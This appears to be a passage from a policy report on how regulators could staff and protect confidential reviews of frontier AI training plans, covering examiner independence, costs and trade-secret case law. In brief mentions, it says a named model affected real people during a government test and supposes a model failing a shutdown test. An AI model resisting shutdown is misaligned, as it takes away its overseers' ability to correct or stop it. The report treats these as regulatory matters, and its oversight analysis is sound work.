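A regulator's own staff have the clearest authority to ask questions, and no developer pays them. The UK's AI Security Institute shows that a government can recruit people with the right skills. In 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff and an annual budget of £66 million, and it advertised technical posts paying up to about £145,000. It has since tested unreleased models from leading developers. But even a strong team can make a serious mistake. The institute also ran the test in which Claude Mythos 5 affected real people and organisations.

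The institute tests models after training, and developers give it access voluntarily. To examine forecasts, it would need more staff who understand how companies plan training runs and permission to see files sent to an American regulator.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, started from a much smaller base. Congress allowed up to $10 million for its predecessor in the 2024 financial year. Pay is another constraint. The main federal pay scale stops at a little under $200,000 a year, and special permission for critical posts usually raises that limit only to about $250,000. Senior researchers at frontier companies can earn several times that, much of it in shares.

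The government has ways to recruit quickly. Until the end of 2028, a special authority lets agencies fill many AI jobs without the usual competition. Agencies can also borrow staff from universities and nonprofits for up to two years at a time, usually with one extension. Borrowed staff may bring very recent experience, but they leave soon after learning how to examine a submission.

The European Commission's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, though many worked on policy and on promoting AI rather than testing it. It hires many of its technical experts on contracts limited to six years in total. The AI Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate models on its behalf, and in 2025 it advertised contracts worth about €9 million for technical help with AI safety. The Commission could also use outside experts to examine a forecast sent with an early notice, as long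 as their contracts covered work before a model existed.

### Research centres with clearances

Some of the evidence may be classified. President Trump's June order created a secret test of cyber capability, and an examiner without a security clearance couldn't compare a developer's forecast with earlier results on that test. A top-secret clearance often takes many months, so the regulator would have to start the process long before the first submission arrived.

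The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) suggests that the Defense Department designate federally funded research and development centres as assessors. These are private or university-run organisations that do long-term work for a government sponsor. The paper names four, run by MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT and Carnegie Mellon University. They already have secure buildings, technical staff with security clearances and contracts with the department.

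Under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it. The proposal would put an outside assessor between the developers and the agencies, and leave the final decision to officials with clearances. It borrows this arrangement from FedRAMP, the programme in which outside assessors check the security of cloud services before federal agencies use them. The order's review happens just before release, so the centres would need a new assignment to examine files before training.

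The Federation of American Scientists argues that the centres have no stake in the result, because their agreements with sponsors restrict outside work and they don't depend on developers' money. That is an advantage over private auditors. But the centres depend on the Defense Department, which is also a large customer for AI and has fought publicly with Anthropic over military use of its models. A developer in such a dispute could reasonably doubt that an assessor funded by the department was neutral. The Commerce Department could reduce this problem by commissioning the work itself and receiving the results directly.

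The centres' other limitation is likely to be inexperience with large training runs. Their staff know cybersecurity well, but few will have planned a run of 10^26 FLOP. The centres aren't bound by civil-service pay scales, so they could compete somewhat better than CAISI for people with that experience.

### Licensed private auditors

The FRONTIER Act would license independent verification organisations (IVOs). To get a licence, an applicant would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit a plan describing its tests, methods, technical staff and subcontractors. The Under Secretary for AI Security would have to find every part of the plan adequate to ensure that the models the applicant assessed reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as a level at which a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

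That is a demanding standard for a field in which METR doubts that a leading developer's methods would detect a rise in risk. If the Under Secretary applied it strictly, nobody might qualify for years, and developers would have no duty to hire an IVO in the meantime, because that duty begins up to a year after the first IVO able to take a client gets its licence. Applying the standard loosely would give the public more confidence in licences than the methods justify. A provisional licence for narrower tasks, such as repeating capability tests, would avoid the choice between the two.

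Only very large developers would have to hire an IVO, and they would choose which one. The bill, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, requires them to "retain" a licensed IVO but has no explicit rule on how the IVO is paid. For separate annual compliance audits, it forbids payments that depend on the result and bars the auditor and developer from having a financial interest in each other. The Under Secretary must write rules on IVOs' conflicts of interest and funding, and those rules could include the same limits.

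An IVO would have access to the developer's staff, systems and unredacted records. At least every six months, it would send a report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't negotiate changes first. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it would fix any problems, and the IVO would then have seven days to say whether the plan was good enough. If the IVO found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

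The six-month reporting interval is poorly suited to examining a training run before it starts. If an IVO reported on 15 February, its next report might not be due until 15 August, and pretraining in the specimen would begin and end between those dates. The IVO would have to report within seven days if it decided that new information had overturned an earlier finding, and a surprising checkpoint score might qualify. To make IVOs useful before training, Congress could require an extra report for each planned run, due a week before the run starts.

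The Under Secretary would have to revoke a licence in several cases:

- The IVO's plan was materially misleading, or the IVO departed from it in a way that seriously weakened its work.
- A material change compromised its independence from the industry.
- New technology made its methods obsolete.
- A model it had verified fell short of acceptable risk mitigation. The IVO could keep its licence if it had found the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make.

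The last rule gives an IVO a strong reason to report problems, but it may also lead IVOs to report so many that officials overlook the important ones. Losing the licence would be the main sanction, since the bill's section on IVOs imposes fines on developers but not on IVOs. The bill also protects IVOs from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they assessed, except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. Without some protection, few firms could get insurance against a disaster that might cost billions. But the protection is so broad that the regulator would have to provide most of the discipline that other auditors get from fear of lawsuits.

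### California's new auditing laws

California has already created a state version of independent verification organizations (IVOs), but no developer has to use one. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which reproduces the bill's text, shows that the Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish the criteria for becoming an IVO. An IVO may accept reasonable market rates from the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. Sen. Jerry McNerney, the law's author, describes it as a voluntary framework in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

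An earlier version of the law would have given developers a stronger reason to hire an IVO, because they could have used its certification as a defence in some lawsuits. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence but isn't conclusive. The criteria also concern an IVO's ability to assess a model "in operation", so an organisation could meet them without knowing how to judge a capability forecast.

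AB 1405 deals with auditors more generally. From 1 January 2029, nobody may carry out certain audits of compliance with state law without registering, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The public will be able to report misconduct by registered auditors, and the agency can remove offenders from the register. The agency estimated that running the system under an earlier version of the bill would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025).

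Legislators had tried several times to make audits compulsory, but as of July 2026 none of the attempts listed by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had succeeded. An early version of SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, but the enacted version did not. Business groups opposing AB 1405 had called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent", with too few standards and resources. They had a point, but an auditing industry is unlikely to develop until developers are required to hire auditors. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that she saw the two laws as a first step towards a system in which more audits are required or expected. OpenAI also welcomed the laws but said it would prefer a federal requirement.

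### Evaluators inside the company

AB 1 would go much further by placing evaluators inside every developer that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier research. According to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the state would assign them so that a developer couldn't choose a lenient one. In September, more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter calling for standards for independent evaluators (Johnson, 2026, *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, CalMatters). Newsom had also asked a group of experts to advise him by November on whether to require embedded evaluators. Mowshowitz writes that AB 1 and its companion bill SB 27 carry out the recommendations of a recent administration report and in places go beyond them.

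AB 1 ties its risk assessments to internal use and release, but an evaluator already working on site could learn about a training run months before it starts. She could watch the small runs as they finish, see which results the company leaves out of its file and hear engineers disagree about the forecast. When the company submitted the file, she could tell the regulator within a day or two whether it matched what she had seen, faster than any outside team could.

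Daily contact with a company also makes it harder for an evaluator to stay critical. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps resident inspectors at every operating nuclear plant, normally moves them after at most seven years so that they stay objective. AI companies change so quickly that a limit of 12 to 18 months might be better. An evaluator would also need the right to report directly to the state without the company's permission, and a guarantee that the company could not have her removed for what she reported.

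One evaluator can't cover biology, cyberattacks and the statistics of forecasting, so she would still need to consult specialists. The main arrangements for examining submissions therefore complement each other quite well.

| Arrangement | Skill | Independence | Speed | Cost | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government experts | Strong in the UK; low pay limits recruitment in the US | No developer pays them, but politicians can press them | Good, if already hired | Moderate, paid by taxpayers or through fees | Good; clearances take months |
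| Federally funded research centres | Strong on cybersecurity, weaker on planning large runs | High from developers, low from their sponsor | Good for cleared staff; an extra step in the process | Moderate to high | Best |
| Licensed private auditors | Could be high, but few exist | Weakest if the developer chooses and pays | Six-monthly reports are too slow without an extra one | High, paid by developers | Varies by firm |
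| Embedded evaluators | Broad knowledge of one company; need specialists | Good if the state assigns and rotates them | Fastest | High per company | Material can stay on site |

Government experts are the best choice to lead the review of disclosures made before training, because they can compare files from rival companies and already have a duty to the public. Embedded evaluators would be most useful for speeding up the review, and research centres would be most useful for helping with classified tests. Private auditors could add capacity once their methods have been shown to work.

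### Keeping the examiners independent

Johnson describes evaluators as people who audit systems "on behalf of the companies that create them", and lists conflicts of interest among the problems California is grappling with. There are only a handful of very large developers, so an IVO might have just two clients and could lose half its income if one left. A developer wouldn't have to demand a favourable report, because both sides would know that a harsh one might lose the IVO a client.

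Evidence from pollution audits suggests that changing who chooses and pays auditors can make their reports much more accurate. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants normally chose and paid their own auditors. Those auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when 59% actually did. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other inspectors check a sample of their readings. The randomly assigned auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied, and the plants reduced their pollution.

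Repeat checks would be less conclusive for AI because the risk from a future model is harder to measure than smoke, but random assignment and pooled payment should still work. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that Anthropic's own June framework suggested government or pooled funding to keep evaluators financially independent of any one developer. Congress could require developers to pay into a fund according to their research spending and have the Under Secretary choose each developer's IVO. If Congress let developers choose instead, it could at least require them to keep the same IVO for several years and explain any early change to the regulator.

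It is harder to stop people from moving between auditing and jobs at the companies they audit. An early version of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final law bars an auditor from seeking or accepting such a job only while taking part in the audit, though it also generally prohibits relationships that would impair independence. An auditor could therefore sign a favourable report and start negotiating a job with the company a few days later. Restoring the 12-month ban would make that less tempting, but good people may refuse the work if it would set their careers back a year. Paying part of their salary during the wait would make a ban much easier to defend.

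This field is so closely connected that a rule excluding everyone with recent ties to an AI developer would exclude many of the people who understand the work. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), argues that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating and assessing AI. Of the 18 writers and advisers it lists, one has since moved to Anthropic, one to OpenAI and one to the California office that receives developers' risk summaries. These moves are not improper. SB 813 even requires the state's working groups to include engineers from competing AI companies.

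A more practical rule would bar examiners only from files submitted by a recent employer or a company in which they hold shares. They might still favour or resent that company's competitors, so a second examiner without industry ties should check their most important judgements.

Examiners can be captured without taking money from a company, if they gradually come to see risks as it does. Besides rotating staff, the regulator could have a second team review one file in five without seeing the first team's findings. Disagreements between the teams would show where the judgement was weak. The regulator could also publish how accurate the examiners' forecasts were, without naming companies, which would give the examiners a reputation to protect.

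More money and training would gradually enlarge the pool of experts. The FRONTIER Act would let IVOs subcontract specialised work while remaining responsible for the result. It would also require the Government Accountability Office to report every year on whether the market had enough independent IVOs. If the reports showed a shortage, Congress could fund new organisations or move more of the work to government staff.

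### A staff for ten submissions a year

A rough estimate of the team size the regulator would need assumes that each initial review takes four weeks, that the company cooperates, and that each training run later produces six updates, such as checkpoint results. The hours are guesses based on the tasks described above, since nobody has yet operated such a system.

| Work on one submission | Person-weeks |
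|---|---|
| Checking compute and forecasts: 2 people for 3 weeks | 6 |
| Repeating cyber and biology tests: 4 people for 4 weeks | 16 |
| Checking security, monitoring and shutdown: 2 people for 2 weeks | 4 |
| Interviews and internal records: 2 people for 2 weeks | 4 |
| Leading the review and writing it up: 1 person for 4 weeks | 4 |
| **Initial review** | **34** |
| Six later updates, at 3 person-weeks each | 18 |
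| Comparing the forecasts with the final results | 4 |
| **Total** | **56** |

Examining ten submissions a year would take 560 person-weeks. If each examiner has 40 weeks a year for this work after holidays, training and other duties, 14 examiners would be enough on average.

Submissions won't arrive evenly, though. Even if the ten came at random, there would be nearly a 50% chance of three or more arriving in the same calendar month, and competitors often start large runs at about the same time. Three initial reviews in four weeks would need about 26 people. Another eight to build and maintain tests, and six for management, computing and security, would bring the total to 40.

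At $350,000 a person, including overheads, the staff would cost $14 million a year. Running a costly simulated-network test 100 times per submission would add $3 million to $5 million, and repeating one small run per submission would add $1.4 million. The total is about $18 million to $20 million, or up to $2 million per submission. A filing fee could reasonably cover that, since it is about 1.4% of a $140 million training run.

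The estimate depends most on the filing deadline. If companies filed 60 days before a run instead of 30, three simultaneous reviews would need about 13 people, half as many. AI tools could further reduce the staff needed by refitting curves and searching test records. But Anthropic's first search of its own records missed one of its four break-ins, so people would still need to check the results. The regulator would also have to think carefully before using one developer's model to examine another's plans.

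The UK institute already employs more technical people than this, but they have plenty of other work. The $10 million that Congress allowed for CAISI's predecessor would cover only about half the estimated yearly cost. If the regulator started hiring on the day the duty took effect, the first submissions would probably arrive before its staff had their clearances.

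## Does trade-secret law let a developer refuse?

Examiners would need test results, data descriptions and training plans that developers show to very few outsiders. A developer could object that the government has no right to see its trade secrets. If a statute required developers to file this information and kept it confidential, the objection would probably fail. The developer would have a much stronger case if officials published its training methods, and most of the important court decisions concern such publication.

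### What a company could lose

The leading developers use similar chips and read the same research papers, so much of their advantage lies in details they don't publish. These include the mixture of training data, the settings for reinforcement learning and the experiments that failed. If a company found a data mixture that reached the same performance with 20% less compute, it would save $28 million on a run that would otherwise cost $140 million, and it would save again on later runs. A competitor that learned the mixture would get the same savings without paying for the experiments behind it.

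Plans are also valuable, because a competitor that knew in January what the company expected from a training run starting in March could change its own prices, release dates or research before the new model existed.

Patents protect this kind of knowledge poorly. A patent owner can stop others from using an invention, but has to publish how it works. American courts also refuse patents on abstract ideas, including mathematical formulas. Even with a patent, a company could hardly tell whether a competitor was using its data mixture inside a private data centre. Companies therefore rely heavily on secrecy. In *Kewanee Oil Co. v. Bicron Corp.* (Burger, 1974), the Supreme Court held that federal patent law does not prevent states from protecting trade secrets.

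Once a training method leaks, though, a court can't make competitors forget it. A developer could argue that every extra copy of its plans is a risk, and that a regulator holding files from every leading company would be an obvious target for spies. This is the best version of the objection, because a promise of confidentiality answers it only if the regulator can keep the files secret.

### Which parts of the file are secret

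The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 covers almost any kind of business, scientific or technical information that passes two tests. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and the information must have economic value because others who could profit from it don't know it and can't easily find it out. California's definition is very similar. Stamping "confidential" on a page is therefore not enough to make its contents a trade secret, and the items in the specimen submission would differ widely in how well they meet the two tests.

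| Contents | Secrecy claim | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Data sources, mixture and filtering methods | Strong | A competitor could copy them |
| Results of small runs | Strong | They show which designs work and how efficiently the company trains |
| Post-training plan | Strong | It shows where the company expects its next gains |
| Numbers of parameters and tokens | Strong, unless the company publishes them or the weights | They reveal design choices |
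| Dates and compute | Fairly strong before the run, weaker after release | Competitors could adjust their plans; outsiders can often estimate compute later |
| Capability forecast | Fairly strong until release | It describes a future product; customers can later test the real one |
| Security measures | Uncertain | They help attackers more than competitors, which is a separate reason to keep them confidential |
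| Test results for a released model | Weak | Other people can repeat many of the tests |
| Whether the data includes biological sequences | Weak | A yes or no tells a competitor little |
| Result of the last shutdown test | Weak | Publication would mostly cause embarrassment |
| Names of evaluators and their time for testing | Weak | Competitors could do little with them |

A failed experiment can be a trade secret because knowing about it saves a competitor from repeating it. A failed shutdown test probably lacks the kind of value the Act protects. The company might lose customers if they heard about it, but competitors couldn't use the result to build a better model.

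A file can also be more sensitive than any of its parts. For example, a competitor that had the compute and loss of all 24 small runs could work out the company's scaling law and compare it with its own.

These distinctions are most useful for deciding what a regulator may publish. Even a strong secrecy claim doesn't entitle a developer to withhold the information from the regulator.

### Giving a secret to the government

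Trade-secret law protects owners against misappropriation, which broadly covers acquiring a secret improperly, such as by theft or bribery, or using or revealing it without consent when there was a duty not to. An official does neither by receiving a file that a statute requires the developer to submit.

The Defend Trade Secrets Act removes most remaining doubt by exempting "otherwise lawful activity" by federal, state and local government bodies. The exemption does not cover illegal conduct, and a regulator would still need another law authorising its demand. Private auditors are not exempt, so one that passed a client's training methods to another client could face an ordinary trade-secret lawsuit.

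A developer doesn't necessarily lose a trade secret by filing it with a regulator. An owner loses a secret by telling people who have no duty to keep it confidential, so a statute can preserve the secret by imposing that duty on everyone who reads the filing. Courts do something similar with protective orders when a lawsuit depends on secret documents. xAI, which makes the Grok models, has cited protective orders covering AI training data, including one in a case against OpenAI, as evidence that such data is secret. But protective orders are meant to let companies hand over sensitive material under restrictions, so they support confidential disclosure at least as much as they support xAI's position.

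The Act also protects employees who reveal a trade secret in confidence to an official, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Today, this provision might not protect an engineer who warns an official about an alarming but lawful training plan. If a law required honest forecasts, hiding one would be a violation, and the engineer could report it without fear of a trade-secret claim.

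### The pesticide data

Developers have a better argument under the Constitution than under trade-secret statutes. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (Blackmun, 1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under this clause.

Monsanto had to submit test data to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to register its pesticides for sale. It had spent more than $23.6 million developing its health, safety and environmental data. The law allowed the EPA to publish much of this data and to rely on it when judging other companies' applications. The second power seriously threatened Monsanto because a competitor could register a similar product without repeating the tests.

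The Court decided the case mainly on what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it submitted each piece of data. Congress had changed the rules twice, so the answer depended on which of three periods the data was submitted in.

| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law promised | Would publishing the data, or using it for a competitor, be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | Nothing about health and safety data | No |
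| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | The EPA would not publish trade secrets, or use them for a competitor without consent | Yes, if Monsanto had marked the data as secret and did not receive adequate compensation |
| After 30 September 1978 | Ten years of exclusive use for data on new active ingredients, and a right to compensation up to the 15th year; the public could see most safety data | No |

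For the data from before 1972, Monsanto relied on a criminal statute that punishes federal employees who reveal trade secrets without authority. The Court replied that the statute did not guarantee secrecy, since Congress could authorise disclosure later. It said Monsanto should have known this might happen because pesticides had long been a matter of public concern and regulation. Justice O'Connor thought instead that publishing this data would be a taking, and that the trial court should gather more facts about the EPA's internal use of it.

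From 1972 to 1978, the statute explicitly promised companies secrecy. That promise decided the outcome because it gave Monsanto good reason to expect its data to stay secret, although the data was of the same kind and had the same commercial value as before.

After 1978, Monsanto knew that the EPA could publish its safety data and chose to submit it anyway. The Court said that giving up data in return for the economic advantages of a registration "can hardly be called a taking", as long as the company knows the conditions and they are rationally related to a legitimate government interest.

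Monsanto could not stop the EPA from applying the rules, even where there might have been a taking. A trial judge had blocked the agency, but the Supreme Court reversed him because Monsanto could sue the federal government for compensation. A developer facing a federal disclosure law might likewise eventually win compensation if officials published its secrets, but that would not give it the right to refuse to file.

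### Cigarettes and raisins

Two later cases give governments that want to publish trade secrets less reason to rely on *Monsanto*. *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002) concerned a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to list the ingredients of each brand and allowed the state to publish the lists if doing so could reduce health risks. The federal appeals court in Boston held that the law would take the companies' trade secrets without compensation.

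The companies were already selling a lawful product, and Massachusetts offered them little in return for their recipes. In the lead opinion, quoted in xAI's *Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), Judge Juan Torruella wrote that a state that wants to destroy valuable secrets should have to show "more than a possible beneficial effect". The judges who struck down the law gave different reasons, and the decision doesn't bind courts in California. Still, it suggests that not every connection to safety justifies publication.

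In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court narrowed what counts as a voluntary exchange. A federal programme to support raisin prices required growers to hand over part of their crop, 47% in one year. The government compared the case to Monsanto's and argued that growers accepted the condition by choosing to sell raisins. The Court replied that selling food is not a special benefit from the government. "Raisins are not dangerous pesticides; they are a healthy snack," wrote Chief Justice John Roberts. *Horne* did not overrule Monsanto's case, but made it harder to apply to ordinary business.

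Training a frontier model is a little like both activities. It can create serious dangers, as pesticides can, but a company doesn't currently need a licence to do it. If a law required approval before training, the government could argue that the company accepted publication of its data in exchange for permission to train. A law that only required disclosure would be easier to defend in most respects, but it would give the company nothing it didn't already have, so the government would have a weaker basis for publishing its secrets.

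### What an AI statute should promise

Suppose a developer files the specimen submission in January 2027, and in 2029 a new administration wants to publish it. The developer's rights would depend largely on what the statute said at the time of filing.

If the statute promised secrecy, the developer would be in the position Monsanto was in between 1972 and 1978. It would have to file, but it could claim compensation if officials broke the promise.

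If the statute did not address confidentiality, the government would point to Monsanto's earliest data, on which the company lost. The developer could reply that frontier AI has no comparable history of regulation, so it had no reason to expect publication. It could also argue that filing without any duty of confidentiality destroys the secret at once, and ask a court to block the requirement before the deadline. Omitting confidentiality from the statute would therefore invite a lawsuit just before a training run, when a dispute would be especially disruptive.

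If the statute said that officials would publish certain items, the developer would know the terms, as Monsanto did after 1978. But the developer could cite *Horne* and argue that it had received no benefit in return. The government's position would be much safer if officials published only items with weak secrecy claims, such as test scores for a released model.

The 1978 pesticide law is a useful model. It opened most safety data to the public but kept manufacturing processes secret unless disclosing them was necessary to protect against an unreasonable risk of injury. An AI statute could similarly let officials publish a test result showing a dangerous capability without revealing how the model was trained.

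The statute should explicitly promise secrecy for small runs and tests done before the law existed. The file would include them, and the developer had no warning that it would have to share them, so the promise would remove an obvious ground for a claim. The statute should also explicitly let examiners use one company's file to check another's forecast. Monsanto objected to a similar practice because it saved competitors the cost of testing. Comparing two forecasts doesn't save the second company anything, but the regulator shouldn't have to rely on a court to recognize the difference.

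### Oregon's drug prices

A recent case suggests that courts in the western states may give regulators more leeway than the court in Boston did. Oregon requires drug companies to report the costs, profits and reasons behind large price increases. The state normally publishes the reports but withholds trade secrets unless the public interest requires disclosure. PhRMA, an industry association, argued that disclosing trade secrets under this exception without payment would always be unconstitutional.

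The Ninth Circuit rejected that argument in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (Koh and Bea, 2025). The government must pay for property it seizes outright, however good its reasons, but when it regulates property, a court weighs the economic impact, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action. The court applied this second test and found that none of the factors supported PhRMA. Judge Carlos Bea, who thought part of the challenged law violated free speech, agreed that there was no taking because Oregon's trade-secret law had long contained a public-interest exception.

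PhRMA challenged the exception in general, before Oregon had ever used it. A company whose trade secret the state had published might do better. PhRMA has asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, arguing that companies don't give up their claims by working in a regulated industry, according to *Pharma Group Tells Justices Oregon Law Threatens Trade Secrets* (Bloomberg Law, 2026). On 22 June 2026 the justices asked for the federal government's views, which they do in only about a dozen cases a term, according to Morgan's *Justices' "CVSG" Signals Interest in Drug Companies' Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech Law* (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). A ruling for PhRMA could make publishing companies' disclosures riskier under any AI law, though it need not affect confidential filing.

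Oregon's experience also shows how readily companies claim secrecy. By May 2020 they had made 4,865 trade-secret claims in 1,112 reports, or more than four per report. PhRMA put the total at over 10,500 by December 2023. The state had not published any of the information. An AI regulator should expect similar behaviour and should require a specific reason for each claim, since a reviewer can't easily tell which parts of a file are trade secrets if the entire file is marked secret.

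### xAI's challenge to California

The closest test for AI is xAI's lawsuit against AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The summary is due when a developer makes a model available to Californians, well after most training is over. It must cover at least 12 topics, including the sources, size and cleaning of the datasets. The law also covers models released as far back as 2022.

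xAI claims trade secrets in its data sources, the size of its datasets and its cleaning methods. It says that competitors would immediately look for any sources they lacked. Someone training a model on legal documents might use court websites, for instance, while a more resourceful developer also used less obvious collections. xAI describes the steps it takes to protect this information, such as confidentiality agreements and giving staff access only to the datasets they need, for as long as they need them.

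xAI then argues that AB 2013 is a taking under both tests. Publication would destroy its right to keep others out, which it considers an outright seizure. It says publication would also upset its reasonable expectations, because it began investing in its data in early 2023, before legislators had introduced the bill. xAI adds that consumers can't do much with the details, so its competitors would benefit most.

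In March 2026 the trial judge, Jesus Bernal, declined to suspend the law, finding that xAI had not identified its secrets specifically enough. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that xAI acknowledged that many developers' datasets overlap but did not allege that its own were unique, unusually large or small, or cleaned in a distinctive way. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge's criticism of xAI's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals". He accepted that datasets could in principle be trade secrets, so xAI may do better with more evidence.

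The case also raised compelled speech, on which xAI came closer to succeeding. The company appealed in March and called the ruling "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026) reported in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November and had published no decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

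Supporters of the law think xAI exaggerates. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) compares the summary to an ingredient label and points out that the law doesn't require datasets, algorithms or source code. Anthropic and OpenAI have already published summaries. *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), from the nonprofit Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), objects that xAI is claiming secrecy over personal data and copyrighted works it obtained from other people. That is a fair complaint about the company's attitude but a weaker legal argument, because a new combination of public information can be a trade secret.

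CAIDP says that removing certain training data is probably the best safeguard against misuse of AI for biological, chemical and similar weapons, and that outsiders can't tell whether a company has done this without some transparency about its data. Unlike a public summary at release, a confidential filing before training would let a regulator check while the developer can still change the data.

xAI's strongest arguments would be much weaker against that kind of filing. It complains that AB 2013 gives competitors its information and offers no way to mark anything as confidential. Neither would be true of the specimen submission. A developer could still fear leaks, but it would have trouble persuading a court that the government had already taken its property. The ruling also creates an awkward problem for a company that wants to tell the regulator nothing. To prove that something is a secret,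 the company has to describe it quite precisely to a judge.

### The European rule

The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 deals with the question more directly than American law. It defines trade secrets in much the same way, but leaves in place any EU or national rule that requires companies, in the public interest, to disclose information, including trade secrets, to the public or to authorities. It also preserves rules that let authorities release information companies have given them. A developer therefore can't use the directive to avoid sending the European Commission a compute estimate before training, or to withhold evidence that the AI Act requires later.

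A demand for trade secrets still has to be proportionate, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects property and the freedom to conduct a business. A demand for every line of a developer's training code would therefore be much easier to challenge than a demand for its test results. The AI Act also requires officials to protect the confidential information they receive.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice showed how to settle a disputed trade-secret claim. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. When she asked how the system had reached its result, the credit company cited trade secrecy. The court held that a company making such a claim must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interest against the customer's right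 to an explanation. The same procedure would suit AI well, with the regulator seeing everything and then deciding what, if anything, others could see.

### Should safety information be secret at all?

Some American scholars think the law already lets companies keep too much secret. In *The Public History of Trade Secrets* (2022), Amy Kapczynski of Yale argues that the idea of trade secrets as property that companies can assert against the state is fairly recent, and that earlier courts let legislatures require disclosure to protect the public. Even the Monsanto opinion quotes a 1919 decision on food labels, which held that a manufacturer's right to keep its processes secret is subject to the state's power to require a fair description of its products.

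In *Publicizing Corporate Secrets* (2023), Christopher Morten argues that regulators should release more of the information they hold. He proposes that agencies share secrets with selected outsiders, such as independent researchers, under conditions that stop competitors from profiting. He and Kapczynski earlier made a similar case about drug data. Their argument applies to AI too. A regulator with 14 examiners will miss things, and outside specialists might notice a badly designed test or an implausible forecast. The people at risk from a dangerous result also can't respond to it if the company keeps it secret.

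The usual reply is that companies will invest less in research if the government can give away the results. Richard Epstein, a legal scholar who favours strong property rights, argued in 2004 that trade secrets deserve constitutional protection much like other property. Blackmun noted that Monsanto expanded its research and kept submitting data after the 1978 rules, which is modest evidence against the fear of lower investment. But those rules gave the company ten years of exclusive use for some data and a right to compensation afterwards, so Monsanto's response doesn't show how companies would react to immediate publication without payment.

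The risk to candour is more serious for disclosure before training. A capability forecast involves much more judgement than the measurements a pesticide company has to report, which it would be fraud to invent. A developer that expected its forecast to become public could widen the ranges, choose less revealing tests or discuss its real worries only by telephone, and a regulator would struggle to prove that any of this was dishonest. Publishing the forecast after release, beside the model's actual scores, would let outsiders judge the developer's record while giving it less reason to be evasive before training. The training methods could stay secret for longer.

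## How could submitted secrets be kept secret?

American law already punishes officials who leak companies' secrets and lets agencies withhold those secrets from the public, but both protections have gaps that would affect a file on a planned training run. The safest approach is to send the regulator less information. Examiners can inspect the most valuable material on the developer's premises and take away only what they need.

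### Officials who leak

The Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. § 1905) makes it a crime for federal employees to reveal confidential business information they learn at work, unless the law authorises it. Besides trade secrets, the Act covers a company's processes, operations, "style of work", profits and spending. It would therefore protect nearly everything in the specimen submission, probably including a failed shutdown test that isn't a trade secret. Offenders face a fine, up to a year in prison, or both, and must lose their jobs.

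Under the Act, prosecutors must prove the defendant was a federal officer or employee, according to *Protection Of Government Property*, part of an archived Justice Department manual. The Act also covers a few other people, such as company staff on a formal exchange with an agency, but not private auditors. The next section of the Code punishes bank examiners, "public or private", who reveal borrowers' names. Congress could use the same wording in an AI law to cover private auditors.

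*Disclosure of confidential information generally*, from TRAC, a Syracuse University project that tracks federal enforcement, lists only two prosecutions under the Act in the 2026 financial year. Leaks may be rare, or prosecutors may struggle to trace them. The Act's maximum of one year in prison is light for leaking a data mixture that could save a competitor $28 million on one training run. Tax law allows sentences of up to five years and also covers contractors. In January 2024 a judge gave the full five years to Charles Littlejohn, a contractor who had leaked thousands of wealthy Americans' tax records to journalists. The sentence may deter others, but it could not restore the records' secrecy.

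### Requests from the public

Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), anyone, including a developer's competitors, can ask a federal agency for its records. Exemption 4 lets the agency withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information. For decades, many courts treated commercial information as confidential only if releasing it would probably cause "substantial competitive harm".

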